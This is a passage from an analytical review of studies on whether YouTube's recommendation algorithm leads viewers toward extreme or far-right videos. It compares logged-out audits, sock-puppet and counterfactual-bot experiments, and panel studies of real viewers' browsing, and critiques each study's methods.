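| Media to Intellectual Dark Web | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Media to alt-lite | just under 1% | 1.5% |

Only 0.05 percent of the walks through video recommendations reached the alt-right, and even that figure is probably too high. More than three-quarters of the recommended videos came from channels outside the study, but the researchers didn't let these walks leave the studied channels. If 80 percent of suggestions lead outside, someone clicking at random has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of staying within the studied channels for five steps. The walks through channel recommendations could leave, so Ribeiro and colleagues gave them more weight. But these walks followed a list that people saw only if they visited a channel's page.

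The researchers point out that even small percentages could mean many views because the audiences are large, and that personalization might strengthen the effect. That is possible, but they didn't observe anyone following the recommendations. They concluded that the simulations did not allow them to "make bold claims" about whether the recommender steered people toward extremes.

The simulations can't explain the commenters' movements either, because the recommendations came from the summer of 2019, after YouTube had begun demoting borderline content. The comments went back more than a decade and the analysis of them ended with 2018, so a person who moved from the alt-lite to the alt-right in 2016 had seen recommendations from an earlier system.

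### Recommendations that favored mainstream channels

Mark Ledwich, a software engineer, and Anna Zaitsev, a researcher at Berkeley, posted their study online on December 24, 2019. It covered 816 channels that devoted more than 30 percent of their content to politics or culture. Most had more than 10,000 subscribers. A program without a viewing history collected the recommendations every day, more than 23 million in all, according to Tubefilter. Ledwich said the results described the "late 2019 algorithm".

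Ledwich, Zaitsev and a volunteer each watched more than 60 hours of video to label the channels. They chose from 18 labels, such as "libertarian", "conspiracy" and "white identitarian", and kept a label only if a majority agreed on it. They then combined the labels into broader groups for the analysis.

Their main improvement was to take the size of each channel's audience into account. They estimated how many times people saw a recommendation from channel A to channel B as

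impressions = (share of A's recommendations that lead to B) × (A's views) × 10

If video A gets 1,000 views a day and each view shows the top ten suggestions, those suggestions get 10,000 impressions. If 3 percent of A's recommendations lead to video B, B gets an estimated 300 impressions a day from A. This method is better than counting links, but it assumes that every viewer sees all ten suggestions, and it doesn't estimate clicks.

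Ledwich and Zaitsev found that recommendations mostly led to mainstream media and large partisan channels. Of the recommendations from center and left-leaning mainstream channels, 51 percent led to channels in the same group, 18 percent to the partisan left and 11 percent to the partisan right. Fox News received more than half of the recommendations to the partisan right. Recommendations from conspiracy channels to partisan-right channels produced 5.5 million more impressions a day than recommendations in the other direction.

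They used these results to test four claims. They found partial support for the claim that recommendations keep viewers of radical videos among similar ones. Recommendations on many groups' videos often led to more videos from the same group, but this was rare for conspiracy and white identitarian channels. They rejected the claims that YouTube favored right-wing videos, exposed people to more extreme videos than they would otherwise seek out, or led viewers of mainstream channels to the extreme right.

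Viewers can still be shown extreme videos when the net flow of recommendations is toward the mainstream. Suppose conspiracy channels get 1 million views a day and half of their recommendations lead to mainstream channels, while mainstream channels get 20 million views and 1 percent of their recommendations lead to conspiracy channels. The formula gives 5 million daily impressions toward the mainstream and 2 million toward conspiracy channels. The net flow favors the mainstream, but mainstream viewers still see 2 million recommendations for conspiracy videos every day. Ledwich and Zaitsev make a better argument against such exposure when they report that conspiracy and white identitarian channels received almost no recommendations from any group.

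YouTube had been demoting borderline videos since January 2019, so the study's result may show that the demotion worked, not that earlier critics were wrong. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) interprets the finding as a sign that rabbit-hole effects had declined. But showing a decline requires measurements from at least two dates, and these results describe the recommender only in late 2019.

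The two studies are also hard to compare because they label channels differently. Ledwich and Zaitsev classified Stefan Molyneux, whose videos started Caleb Cain's shift to the right, as white identitarian, while Ribeiro and colleagues put him in the alt-lite. A recommendation from a podcast to Molyneux would count as a step to the extreme in the first study but not the second. He had 193 million views in Ribeiro and colleagues' data, three times as many as the most-viewed channel they labeled alt-right.

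### The argument over logged-out data

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who had spent a year studying radicalization on YouTube with his students, objected that Ledwich and Zaitsev had collected recommendations without logging in and had no model of how users behave. Tubefilter quoted him as saying, "Whatever they measured, it's not radicalization." He and his students had decided that outsiders had no good way to study radicalization quantitatively. Kevin Roose added that researchers would need personalized data from the same people over time.

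Ledwich and Zaitsev acknowledged that personalized recommendations might differ, but they didn't expect a drastic difference because they thought it would be odd for YouTube to apply vastly different criteria to logged-in users. But the same criteria can produce very different recommendations for different viewers. In the earlier example of a conspiracy video that fascinates 50 people in 1,000, ranking by expected watch time puts the cooking video first for a viewer YouTube knows nothing about, but the conspiracy video first for those 50. An audit without a viewing history would correctly report the first result and miss the second.

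In *A critique of "Algorithmic Extremism"*, McCann points out that the YouTube paper Ledwich and Zaitsev cited for their assumption also describes recommendations that use a viewer's history. McCann considered the data valuable and rewrote the study's abstract to limit its conclusions to new users without a viewing history. That seems the fairest reading of the results.

In a reply to Narayanan, the two researchers argued that measuring recommendations was useful in itself and could inform more qualitative research. According to Quartz's *It's hard to know if YouTube's algorithm promotes radicalization*, they also cited "real-world feedback" from conspiracy theorists who complained that YouTube was sending their traffic to Fox News. The complaints fit the data, but they came from uploaders who had lost traffic, so they are weak evidence of what a regular viewer of conspiracy videos saw.

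The researchers described their conclusion in different ways. They wrote in their abstract that the recommender "actively discourages" people from visiting extremist content, and Ledwich tweeted that it had "a deradicalizing influence". Zaitsev told an interviewer, "We don't really claim that it does deradicalize," and called it a leap to say that the recommender radicalizes people. She later denied distancing herself from Ledwich. Her more cautious claim fits the evidence better, since they had no data on anyone's beliefs or viewing.

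Ledwich pointed out in response, in Columbia Journalism Review's *The YouTube 'radicalization engine' debate continues* (2020), that much of the research used to support the radicalization theory also lacked personalized data. Chaslot's program had no viewing history, and Ribeiro and colleagues didn't log in. Zeynep Tufekci mocked people who studied recommendations without logging in, but her own 2018 essay had relied partly on Chaslot's data. Other critics applied the objection more consistently. In January 2020 Tubefilter covered the Ribeiro study under the headline *This Is Why Researchers Studying Radicalization On YouTube Need To Be Logged In*. *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content* lists missing personalization as a limitation of both studies.

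Logged-out data still has some use despite Narayanan's objection. Suggestions also depend on the current video, so each click can lead to something more extreme even if YouTube knows nothing else about the viewer. Tubefilter therefore went too far when it claimed that the recommender was "literally incapable" of leading a logged-out viewer to increasingly radical videos. The walks through channel recommendations found such paths, though few reached the alt-right.

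These audits are good for finding out what YouTube shows people who have expressed no interest in extreme videos. If YouTube repeatedly recommends an extreme video beside mainstream news to a program with no viewing history, it is recommending that video to people who haven't asked for it. YouTube may still recommend the video to people with particular histories even if it never appears in the audit. Finding such a recommendation is therefore more informative than not finding one, but neither result measures how many people saw or followed it.

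To work out how much recommendations contributed to a video's views, researchers would need to know how often YouTube recommended it and how many people clicked on those recommendations. Chaslot gave MIT Technology Review the example of a video about a school shooting with 2.5 million views. YouTube might have recommended it 50 million times to get them, or only 500,000 times before people spread it by sharing. YouTube didn't respond when Quartz asked in December 2019 whether it would release such counts.

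## Audits with trained accounts and copied histories

Researchers use sock puppets to study what YouTube recommends to people it already has data on, which logged-out audits can't show. Sock puppets are automated accounts that watch a chosen set of videos and then record the recommendations they get. Because researchers choose the viewing histories, they can compare accounts that differ in little else.

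### Building a sock puppet

A sock puppet is a program that controls a web browser, plays videos in a set order and saves the recommendations on each page. For *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (2021), Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues gave all their accounts the same birth date and location and left the gender undisclosed. They ran ten identical accounts for each topic because YouTube's recommendations also vary by chance. In a trial, accounts with identical settings shared only about 70 percent of their recommended videos.

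Researchers disagree about how much an account needs to watch. Tomlein and colleagues played each video for up to 30 minutes. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) played 100 videos for 30 seconds each in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. For *Men, algorithms and how YouTube shapes media consumption*, analysts at ISD, a research organization that studies extremism, trained three accounts by hand, watching at least 150 videos in full on each. Thirty seconds may be too little because YouTube's 2016 candidate network learned from completed watches, so leaving a long video after half a minute may not count as interest.

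Most audits record the homepage, the suggestions beside a video, search results, or a combination. The homepage shows the effect of a viewing history most clearly because no current video influences it. Suggestions beside a video depend on both the history and the video, so they can be compared between two accounts only when both are watching the same video. Papadamou (2021), in *Characterizing Abhorrent, Misinformative, and Mistargeted Content on YouTube*, found pseudoscience more often in search results than in recommendations on the homepage or beside videos.

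Someone then has to judge the recommended videos. Tomlein's team labeled 2,914 of them by hand. They scored a video 1 if it promoted misinformation, −1 if it debunked it and 0 if it did neither, so the average for a list runs from −1 to 1. Haroon and colleagues needed a faster method for hundreds of thousands of videos, so they looked at who had shared each one on Twitter. They counted the well-known left-wing (L) and right-wing (R) figures whom those people followed, and calculated

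slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

If the count is 30 right-wing figures and 10 left-wing ones, the slant is 0.5. The slant measures the politics of a video's audience, not its content. A lecture on tax policy that only conservatives shared could score +1, and so could a white nationalist's speech.

### Accounts that watch conspiracy videos

*Measuring Misinformation in Video Search Platforms* (Hussein, Juneja and Mitra, 2020) reports an early audit of this kind, carried out in 2019. It covered conspiracy theories about September 11, the moon landing, the flat earth, vaccines and "chemtrails", the supposed poisons in aircraft trails. Each account watched 20 popular videos on one of these subjects, either all promoting the theory, all debunking it or all neutral.

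Juneja and Mitra (2020) report a filter bubble in recommendations for every subject except vaccines, meaning that accounts that watched conspiracy videos got more of them. This finding appears in *Investigating the impact of personalization on misinformation present in algorithmically curated content*, a shorter version of the study. The detailed results show the pattern clearly for September 11 and chemtrails, but are mixed for the flat earth. On that subject, the conspiracy accounts got more misinformation than the debunking accounts in the Up Next slot, but less in the other top five suggestions. Accounts that watched anti-vaccine videos got more debunking videos than the others did, which Juneja and Mitra attribute to YouTube's efforts against anti-vaccine recommendations. But those accounts also got more misinformation in their search results.

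It is hard to tell how much of this difference came from the accounts' histories, because the program recorded the suggestions beside whatever video each account was watching. The conspiracy accounts were watching conspiracy videos while the debunking accounts watched debunking ones, so some of the difference would have appeared even if YouTube had kept no history for either account.

Tomlein and colleagues partly avoided this problem when they returned to the same five subjects in March 2021. They used their accounts to play 40 conspiracy videos and then 40 debunking ones, to test whether a person could leave a filter bubble as well as enter one. The table gives the average score of the top ten suggestions for four of the subjects, where a higher score means more misinformation.

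| Subject | At the start | After 40 conspiracy videos | After 40 debunking videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 11 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Chemtrails | 0.00 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| Flat earth | −0.17 | −0.06 | −0.47 |
| Moon landing | −0.20 | −0.40 | −0.42 |

The first two columns both come from suggestions beside conspiracy videos, so the watch history accounts for most of the change between them. Of these four subjects, suggestions got significantly worse only for September 11, where the share promoting the conspiracy theory rose from 14 to 43 percent. They also got worse for vaccines, the fifth subject, where the share rose from 2 to 13 percent. Watching 40 conspiracy videos therefore produced a clear bubble in two of the five subjects.

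The later improvement is harder to interpret because by then the accounts were watching debunking videos, which tend to have better suggestions beside them. Homepage recommendations could have settled the question, but the researchers didn't label the more than 116,000 that the program collected.

They also compared their 2021 results with those from 2019 and found no significant improvement overall. Suggestions about the moon landing got better, while those about vaccines got worse. Among accounts that watched anti-vaccine videos, the share of debunking videos in the Up Next slot fell from 77 to 19 percent, though neutral videos mostly took their place. The 2021 accounts had watched about twice as many conspiracy videos by the time of the comparison, which could have hidden some improvement. Both audits also took place after the 2019 demotion began.

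Viewing history also affected recommendations of Arabic videos. In *Deradicalizing YouTube*, Albadi, Kurdi and Mishra (2022) built eight profiles over nine weeks that varied in gender, Islamic denomination and religious views. Personalization made YouTube 46 percent more likely to recommend a video promoting religious hatred. Radical Shia profiles got 29 percent more recommendations for hateful videos than moderate Shia profiles did.

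### A hundred thousand partisan accounts

Haroon and colleagues trained about 100,000 sock puppets in five political categories, from very left to very right. After training, each one saved its homepage, opened a randomly chosen political video, and followed the Up Next suggestion 20 times, as autoplay would.

The homepages reflected the training. The first recommendation was very left for 58 percent of the very-left accounts and very right for 65.5 percent of the very-right ones. Among the first eight recommendations, the shares were 33.6 and 48 percent. But the first recommendation leaned right for about 16 percent of the very-left accounts and left for about 8 percent of the very-right ones.

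The evidence of a steady climb is much weaker in the Up Next trails. For very-right accounts, very-right videos were 1.7 times as common at the first step as among the starting videos, and 1.37 times as common at the twentieth. If a fifth of the starting videos were very right, that share would rise to 34 percent at the first step and then fall to 27 percent by the twentieth. Haroon and colleagues report a 37 percent increase, which is correct for the whole trail, but the share peaked at the first suggestion. There was little change for very-left accounts.

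To test whether the videos became more extreme, the researchers tracked the average slant of the very-right videos that very-right accounts watched. It moved from 0.77 to 0.79, and the equivalent figure for very-left accounts moved from −0.75 to −0.79. These changes are tiny, but the measure could miss larger ones. It includes only videos that already score beyond 0.6, and a partisan news clip and a white nationalist's speech would score the same if the same people shared them.

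The researchers softened their interpretation between preprint and publication. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?*, a 2022 preprint, reported that the very-right average moved from 0.78 to 0.83 and the very-left average from −0.80 to −0.86, and concluded that recommendations led to "increasingly radical content". The published version calls the shifts small.

The paper puts more weight on a different result. Earlier researchers had compiled lists of 4,150 channels that Haroon and colleagues call problematic and did not use to train their accounts. These channels' share of Up Next recommendations rose from 1.2 percent at the first step to 2.5 percent at the tenth, then fell somewhat. About 36 percent of the accounts encountered at least one of the channels. That figure is consistent with the much smaller shares, since a 2.2 percent chance at each of 20 steps gives a 36 percent chance of at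 least one encounter.

This is the study's best evidence that following recommendations can lead to fringe channels. But the lists are broad, covering socialists, religious conservatives and the Intellectual Dark Web of Joe Rogan and Jordan Peterson. Center accounts got 16,101 recommendations to listed channels, compared with 22,146 for very-right accounts. If the groups were the same size, most of the exposure didn't depend on having a very-right history.

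### Changing the recommendations from outside

The 2022 preprint also tested CenterTube, a method for balancing a viewer's recommendations without YouTube's cooperation. It would run in the viewer's browser and play extra videos in the background while the viewer is away, changing the history that YouTube works from. A program trained by reinforcement learning looks at the slant of the videos on the homepage and chooses whether to play a left, center or right video next. Its reward is

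reward = −|average slant of the homepage|

so the best possible score is zero.

After 100 extra videos, the left-wing share of left-leaning accounts' homepages fell from 51 to 37 percent, and the right-wing share rose from 17 to 27 percent. Right-leaning accounts' homepages changed much less, with the right-wing share falling from 45 to 42 percent and the center share from 32 to 28 percent.

CenterTube's reward uses the homepage's average slant as a proxy for how partisan it is, and the proxy is a poor one. A homepage with four videos at −1 and four at +1 gets the same perfect score as one with eight videos at 0. The program can therefore succeed by adding partisan videos from the other side. On right-leaning accounts, the added left-wing videos displaced more center videos than right-wing ones. The sock puppets had also watched only 100 videos beforehand, so 100 more might have less effect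 on recommendations for someone with a history of thousands.

### How quickly recommendations narrow

Le Merrer, Tredan and Yesilkanat (2023), in *Modeling Rabbit-Holes on YouTube*, measured how soon a new account's history affects its recommendations. Their bots watched about five minutes of each of 20 videos from a popular children's channel. To identify children's videos automatically, the researchers checked whether each recommendation was also available on YouTube Kids, the company's separate children's service.

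The share of children's videos among homepage recommendations rose from about 6 percent to about 58 percent, with most of the increase coming within the first three videos. There was no such increase for bots that watched random videos from the homepage.

The researchers then modeled how this might trap a viewer. In a simple version, the recommender keeps a record of the last ten videos the viewer watched. Watching certain kinds of video, called "attractors", sharply reduces the variety of later recommendations. If each attractor makes another more likely, and the viewer accepts the recommendations, a short run of attractors can soon fill the record and sustain itself.

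Le Merrer and colleagues define a rabbit hole as a rapid move away from mainstream recommendations, whatever the subject, so a toddler's account that quickly fills with nursery rhymes would count. Their results show that personalization can be very fast, but not that it leads to more extreme videos.

### Real accounts that follow a rule

Few people watch 100 political videos of one slant and nothing else, so sock puppets may get recommendations that hardly any real person would. Brown, Bisbee and colleagues avoided this in *Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Algorithmic Bias* (2022) by recruiting YouTube users to take part with their own accounts. Participants started from an assigned video and followed an assigned rule, such as always clicking on the suggestion in the same position. The rule kept their own choices during the test from influencing the recommendations, though their existing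 histories still could.

Liberal and conservative participants got increasingly different recommendations as they followed more of them, but the difference was still small by the end, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Further results on YouTube radicalization* (2022). Few participants reached ideologically extreme videos. YouTube moved people of all political views toward moderately conservative content and a narrower range of videos.

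Brown and colleagues published a revised version, *Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, in 2026. They attribute the mild echo chambers mainly to users' own behavior. They also find "content rabbit holes", which arise because the recommender favors videos similar to the current one. As in Le Merrer's study, the term refers to narrowing recommendations and doesn't imply that the videos become more extreme.

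*Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (2023) applied a similar method to election misinformation, using a browser extension to collect Up Next trails from 99 people's accounts. Even trails that started from misleading videos led to few other misleading ones.

Real accounts solve the problem of artificial histories. But when participants must follow a rule, researchers can't see what they would have chosen to watch.

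### Copying a real person's history

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) made that missing comparison in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They selected 125 viewing histories from the browsing records of a panel of 87,988 Americans. Each history was a sequence of 120 videos watched between October 2021 and December 2022. Far-right histories made up about 1 percent of those available, so the researchers oversampled them, choosing 93 far-right histories and 32 mostly centrist ones.

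For each sequence, four logged-in bots watched the first 60 videos. YouTube then had the same viewing history for all four. One bot, the control, went on to watch the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The others chose from the recommendations by rule:

- One always took the Up Next video.
- One picked at random from the top 30 suggestions beside the video.
- One picked at random from the top 15 videos on the homepage.

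The researchers gave each video the partisan score of its channel, with positive scores for the right and negative scores for the left. They then calculated

preference = y_cont − y_alg

Here y_cont is the average score of the videos that the control bot watched, and y_alg is the average for a bot that followed recommendations. For a far-right viewer, a positive result means that the person's own viewing was further to the right than the recommendations, and a negative result means the opposite.

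Suppose the real person's next four videos score 0.30, 0.10, 0.25 and 0.15, averaging 0.20, and the Up Next bot's score 0.15, 0.05, 0.12 and 0.08, averaging 0.10. The preference is the person's average minus the bot's, or 0.10. Scores above 0.16 count as far right on the study's scale, so the person's average is in that range and the bot's is not. If the bot had averaged 0.28 instead, the preference would have been −0.08, which would be evidence that the recommender was amplifying extreme content.

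For centrist viewers, all four bots watched similarly moderate videos. For far-right viewers, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real person had, and the gap was wider for people who had watched more far-right content. Each far-right video in the first 60 added about 0.003 to the gap for the Up Next bot, so 30 of them would add roughly 0.09, slightly more than one standard deviation of the partisan scores. The gap hardly changed over the 60 videos. Homepage recommendations had the strongest moderating effect.

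Hosseinmardi and colleagues also looked at people who had watched several far-right videos in quick succession, a pattern that often comes before more far-right viewing. After bursts of three or four far-right videos, the real people went on to watch more partisan videos than the bots that followed recommendations. The later viewing therefore seems to reflect a change in the person's interests more than an overreaction by YouTube's recommender to the burst.

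The researchers found similar results for far-left viewers, and for far-right accounts that also subscribed to their three most-visited channels. But these results are averages, so they don't rule out that some viewers got recommendations more extreme than their own choices.

### How long past viewing lasts

In a second experiment, Hosseinmardi and colleagues had bots watch either 30 or 120 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switch to a centrist's. They wanted to find the "forgetting time", the number of videos it takes for recommendations to become indistinguishable from those of a centrist who had never watched far-right videos.

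Far-right recommendations beside the video had practically disappeared after 30 to 40 videos, regardless of how many far-right videos the bot had watched before. The homepage changed more slowly. Its average score was close to neutral after about 30 videos, but a few far-right recommendations still appeared after 90, and they took longer to fade if the bot had watched more far-right videos.

The suggestions beside a video may have changed quickly because the bots were now watching centrist videos, even if YouTube still had a record of the old ones. The homepage is therefore a better test of whether past viewing still affects recommendations. It also matters more to someone trying to give up far-right videos, because those videos can reappear there whenever that person opens YouTube.

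The experiment can't show how many weeks this would take. The bots watched for half as long as the real people had, up to ten minutes per video, and fitted several months of viewing into two or three days.

### More partisan than a neutral account, less than the viewer

Haroon and colleagues' results seem to show that YouTube reinforces people's political leanings, while Hosseinmardi and colleagues' results seem to show that it moderates them. Both can be true because the studies use different comparisons. The first compared partisan accounts with center accounts, and the second compared recommendations with what the same person had watched.

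Suppose the far-right viewer in the earlier example averages 0.20, and the bot that copies this person's history and then follows recommendations averages 0.10. A neutral account that follows recommendations averages 0.02. The recommendations are then 0.08 more partisan than those for the neutral account, but 0.10 less partisan than the person's own viewing. Both results will appear whenever

y_neutral < y_alg < y_cont

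A recommender that mixes personal suggestions with popular videos would produce this order. It would give far-right viewers more far-right videos than it gives other people, but also more mainstream videos than they watch by choice. This counts against the claim that YouTube typically pushes such viewers further than they would go themselves. But YouTube still supplies far-right videos to people already interested in them, and critics may reasonably object to that.

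### Do bots choose as people do?

Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that their sock puppets always followed the Up Next suggestion and that the study had no data on what real users click. Always following Up Next is a reasonable model of someone who leaves autoplay running, but a poor model of someone who chooses what to watch. In the reranking study described earlier, YouTube's ordering predicted people's next video only imperfectly, so people often passed over the top suggestion.

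Viewers' choices could make the path of recommendations milder, as in the simulation by Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, or more extreme, if a committed partisan picks the one extreme video on a moderate page.

That second possibility also complicates Hosseinmardi's comparison. Suppose YouTube shows a far-right viewer 20 suggestions, including one far-right video that scores 0.40 and 19 videos that score 0. The viewer picks the far-right video, while a bot that picks at random averages 0.02. The calculated preference is 0.38, so the recommender appears strongly moderating, even though it supplied a video the viewer might never have found otherwise.

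The real histories came from searches, subscriptions and links as well as recommendations, so the control bot copies viewing that YouTube's recommender had partly guided. If earlier recommendations had shaped the person's tastes, the method would treat that influence as part of their preference. The study does measure well the effect of letting the recommender choose instead of the person. Measuring the recommender's whole effect would require knowing what the same person would have watched with no recommendations.

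The Annenberg School for Communication titled its article about the study *The YouTube Algorithm Isn't Radicalizing People*, which overstates the findings. The bots had no beliefs to change, and the experiments took place in early 2023. Hosseinmardi and colleagues limit their conclusions to the period after the 2019 changes.

Experiments with human participants can account for viewers' own choices. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), people watched or skipped a video and then chose the next from four suggestions. The researchers controlled whether most suggestions shared the current video's politics or were evenly balanced.

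### Political bias and short videos

Audits also differ on which side YouTube favors. Haroon and colleagues trained a few dozen accounts on equal numbers of very-left and very-right videos and found that the accounts' homepages leaned heavily right. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* (2023) reached the opposite conclusion using 360 bots with newly created Google accounts. In that study, YouTube pulled viewers away from both political extremes, but more strongly from the far right.

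The two audits labeled videos differently, which may explain some of the disagreement. As with Chaslot's 2016 crawl, a tilt toward one side may also reflect how many videos that side produces or how well they hold viewers' attention.

In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (2026), researchers calculated what mix of videos their bots would have seen if TikTok's recommendations depended only on measures such as plays, likes, shares and followers. The bots' feeds leaned more Republican than those measures could explain.

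The TikTok study is also relevant to YouTube Shorts, because both services play one short video after another as the viewer swipes. There is no list of suggestions for a bot to click on, so it has to signal its interests in other ways, such as how long it stays on each video. The YouTube audits described here mainly tested the homepage, search results and the suggestions beside ordinary videos, and their results may not apply to Shorts.

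## What real viewers watch and whether it changes them

Researchers have followed real viewers instead of bots to find out who watches extreme videos, how those people reach them, and whether the videos change anyone's mind.

### The browsing of 300,000 Americans

Before they built the copied-history bots, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, studied a representative sample of Americans who let the measurement firm Nielsen log the web pages they visited on desktop computers. From January 2016 to December 2019, 309,813 of these panelists visited YouTube and opened videos more than 21 million times. Three of those four years came before YouTube began demoting borderline content, so this is the best record of what people watched in the period the critics described.

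The researchers took their labels for 974 political channels from Ledwich and Zaitsev and from Ribeiro and colleagues. They sorted the channels into far left, left, center, right, far right and "anti-woke", a category that includes most of the Intellectual Dark Web. About a fifth of the videos in the records were no longer available, including all those from the conspiracy channel Infowars. The researchers used a model to predict the missing labels from what people had watched around the same time, and they kept only the more confident predictions, so their totals are minimums.

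In an average month, about 335,000 Americans watched at least one far-right video and 764,000 watched an anti-woke one. The number of people whose political viewing was mainly far right fell slightly after a peak in late 2016, but far-right videos' share of all watch time rose from 0.17 percent in 2016 to 0.30 percent in 2019. The anti-woke share grew faster, from 0.31 to 1.02 percent. Munger and Phillips's finding that far-right viewing peaked in 2017 could still be right, because averages for 2016 and 2019 don't show what happened in between.

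Typical members of the far-right and anti-woke audiences watched for up to almost twice as long each month as typical members of the left, center and right audiences. This seems to conflict with Neal Mohan's claim that extreme content didn't produce more watch time than other kinds. He may have been right about YouTube as a whole, though, since the researchers compared political audiences only with one another, not with music or gaming fans. Devoted viewers may also watch a lot because of who they are, regardless of how gripping the videos are.

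Hosseinmardi and colleagues also used the panel to test whether anti-woke channels were a gateway to the far right. From one month to the next, about 2 percent of the anti-woke audience moved to the far-right audience, while 6 percent of the far-right audience moved the other way. They concluded that the gateway theory lacked support. But the anti-woke audience became much larger than the far-right audience. If the anti-woke audience had 300 members and the far-right audience had 100, six people would move in each direction every month, and the far right would still gain recruits from anti-woke channels.

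### How people reached far-right videos

Nielsen's records don't include recommendations, so the researchers looked at the page each person had visited just before each video.

| Previous page | Far right | Anti-woke | Left | Center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another YouTube video | 35.8% | 38.6% | 40.1% | 32.0% |
| YouTube homepage | 7.9% | 12.0% | 10.7% | 9.4% |
| Outside website | 41.3% | 35.5% | 33.7% | 40.2% |
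| Search | 6.4% | 7.5% | 10.5% | 13.8% |
| Channel page | 6.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% | 1.7% |

If every video that followed the homepage or another video was a recommendation, recommendations supplied about 44 percent of far-right views and 51 percent of left-wing ones. The recommender therefore doesn't seem to have played an unusually large part in far-right viewing, though 44 percent is still a substantial share. These figures are rough because a suggested video opened in a background tab could appear to come from an outside site, and someone going from one video to the next may have followed a link in the description.

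If each recommendation took viewers a little further, far-right videos should become more common as a session goes on. In sessions of 20 or more videos, they were spread almost evenly, with slightly more near the beginning, and they were rarer in long sessions than in short ones. Eighty percent of sessions consisted of a single video, which left recommendations little chance to affect what people watched next. These findings are fairly strong evidence against viewers being drawn into far-right videos in one evening. They are much weaker evidence against a slow change like Caleb Cain's, which took two years, because someone who moved one step further each month could show no visible trend within any session.

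Members of the far-right audience were also about three times as likely as the average YouTube user to visit far-right news sites. Hosseinmardi and colleagues take this as a sign that people bring their tastes to YouTube. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't show whether people visited the sites or watched the videos first, and some may have heard of the sites on YouTube. The records also leave out phones, on which about twice as many people used YouTube.

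### Who was watching in 2020

In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (2022), Chen, Nyhan and colleagues followed far fewer people but could see what YouTube recommended to them. (This is Annie Chen, not Minmin Chen, the Google researcher who worked on Reinforce.) From July to December 2020, 1,181 Americans ran a browser extension that logged their browsing and saved the suggestions beside each YouTube video they opened. Most had answered survey questions about women and race in late 2018. The researchers recruited extra people who had scored high on resentment or used YouTube heavily, then weighted the sample to resemble the adult population.

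The researchers combined earlier lists into 322 "alternative" channels and 290 "extremist" ones. The alternative list covers the Intellectual Dark Web, the alt-lite and men's rights activists. Joe Rogan's channel accounted for more than a fifth of the time people spent watching channels on that list. The extremist list includes white nationalists and Stefan Molyneux.

Over the whole period, 15 percent of participants watched at least one video from an alternative channel and 6 percent watched at least one from an extremist channel, compared with 44 percent for mainstream news. Only 1.7 percent of participants accounted for 80 percent of the time spent on alternative channels, and 0.6 percent for the same share of time on extremist ones. In a sample of this size, 0.6 percent is about seven people, so although viewing was clearly concentrated, more specific claims about the heaviest viewers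 are uncertain.

People who had scored high on hostile sexism in 2018 watched much more of both kinds of channel in 2020. The survey measured hostile sexism from 1 to 5, using statements such as the claim that women who lose fairly to men typically complain of discrimination. The model predicts less than half a minute of alternative videos a week for someone with the lowest score and more than six hours for someone with the highest. The second figure depends heavily on a few heavy viewers, so the direction of the relationship is more reliable than its size. People with higher racial resentment also watched more, but that association disappeared when the model took hostile sexism into account. The two scores were so closely related that their roles are hard to separate.

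Subscribers did most of the viewing. People subscribed to the channel they were watching accounted for 55 percent of views of extremist videos, and people subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 85 percent. For alternative channels, the figures were 61 and 93 percent. A page elsewhere on the web directly preceded 47 percent of extremist views, 52 percent of alternative views, and 42 percent of mainstream news views. About 9 percent of extremist views followed a visit to a fringe social network such as Gab or 4chan.

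When people watched an extremist video, 41 percent of the suggestions beside it still led to other extremist videos. Suggestions for alternative or extremist channels were very rare beside mainstream news and non-political videos. These results agree with the audits that found more partisan recommendations for partisan accounts.

Participants moved from alternative videos to extremist ones about as often as they moved the other way, although Chen and colleagues also suggest that moves from more extreme videos to less extreme ones were rare. They point out that 3.8 percent of extremist views came from alternative videos, while only 0.8 percent of alternative views came from extremist videos. But participants watched six times as many alternative videos. Out of every 100,000 videos watched, about 500 were extremist and 3,000 were alternative, so roughly 19 views were moves from alternative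 to extremist videos (3.8 percent of 500) and 24 were moves in the other direction (0.8 percent of 3,000).

### Four conditions for a rabbit hole

Chen and colleagues defined "rabbit hole" exactly and counted how often one occurred. They applied four conditions in turn, so each row in the table includes only cases that also met the conditions above it.

| Condition | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
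|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The video was from a more extreme type of channel than the one before it | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The person didn't subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The person didn't subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Events that met all four conditions and ended at an extremist channel made up 0.002 percent of visits and involved 1 percent of participants. The two columns give very different impressions because one in ten thousand visits sounds negligible but 3 percent of people in about four months does not.

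The definition counts a single click from a music video to a Joe Rogan video, even if the person closes it after ten seconds and never returns. But it doesn't count someone who moves through ten increasingly hateful videos from extremist channels, because every step stays within the same category. It apparently also leaves out recommendations on the homepage, since the extension saved video pages.

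The count is therefore a reasonable estimate of how often suggestions beside a video introduced people to a more extreme category in late 2020. Such introductions were uncommon, as YouTube had intended when it began demoting borderline content. The researchers call the count a lower bound, partly because the extension worked only in desktop versions of Chrome and Firefox.

### The influence of earlier recommendations

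The biggest objection to reading the 2020 results as a defense of YouTube is that recommendations may already have had their effect by then. Suppose a white nationalist channel had 100 subscribers in 2020. They might all have heard about it on 4chan, or 40 of them might have found it through YouTube's recommendations in 2017 and then subscribed. In either case, all 100 would look like people who had chosen the channel for themselves, and the definition of a rabbit hole would exclude them because they subscribed.

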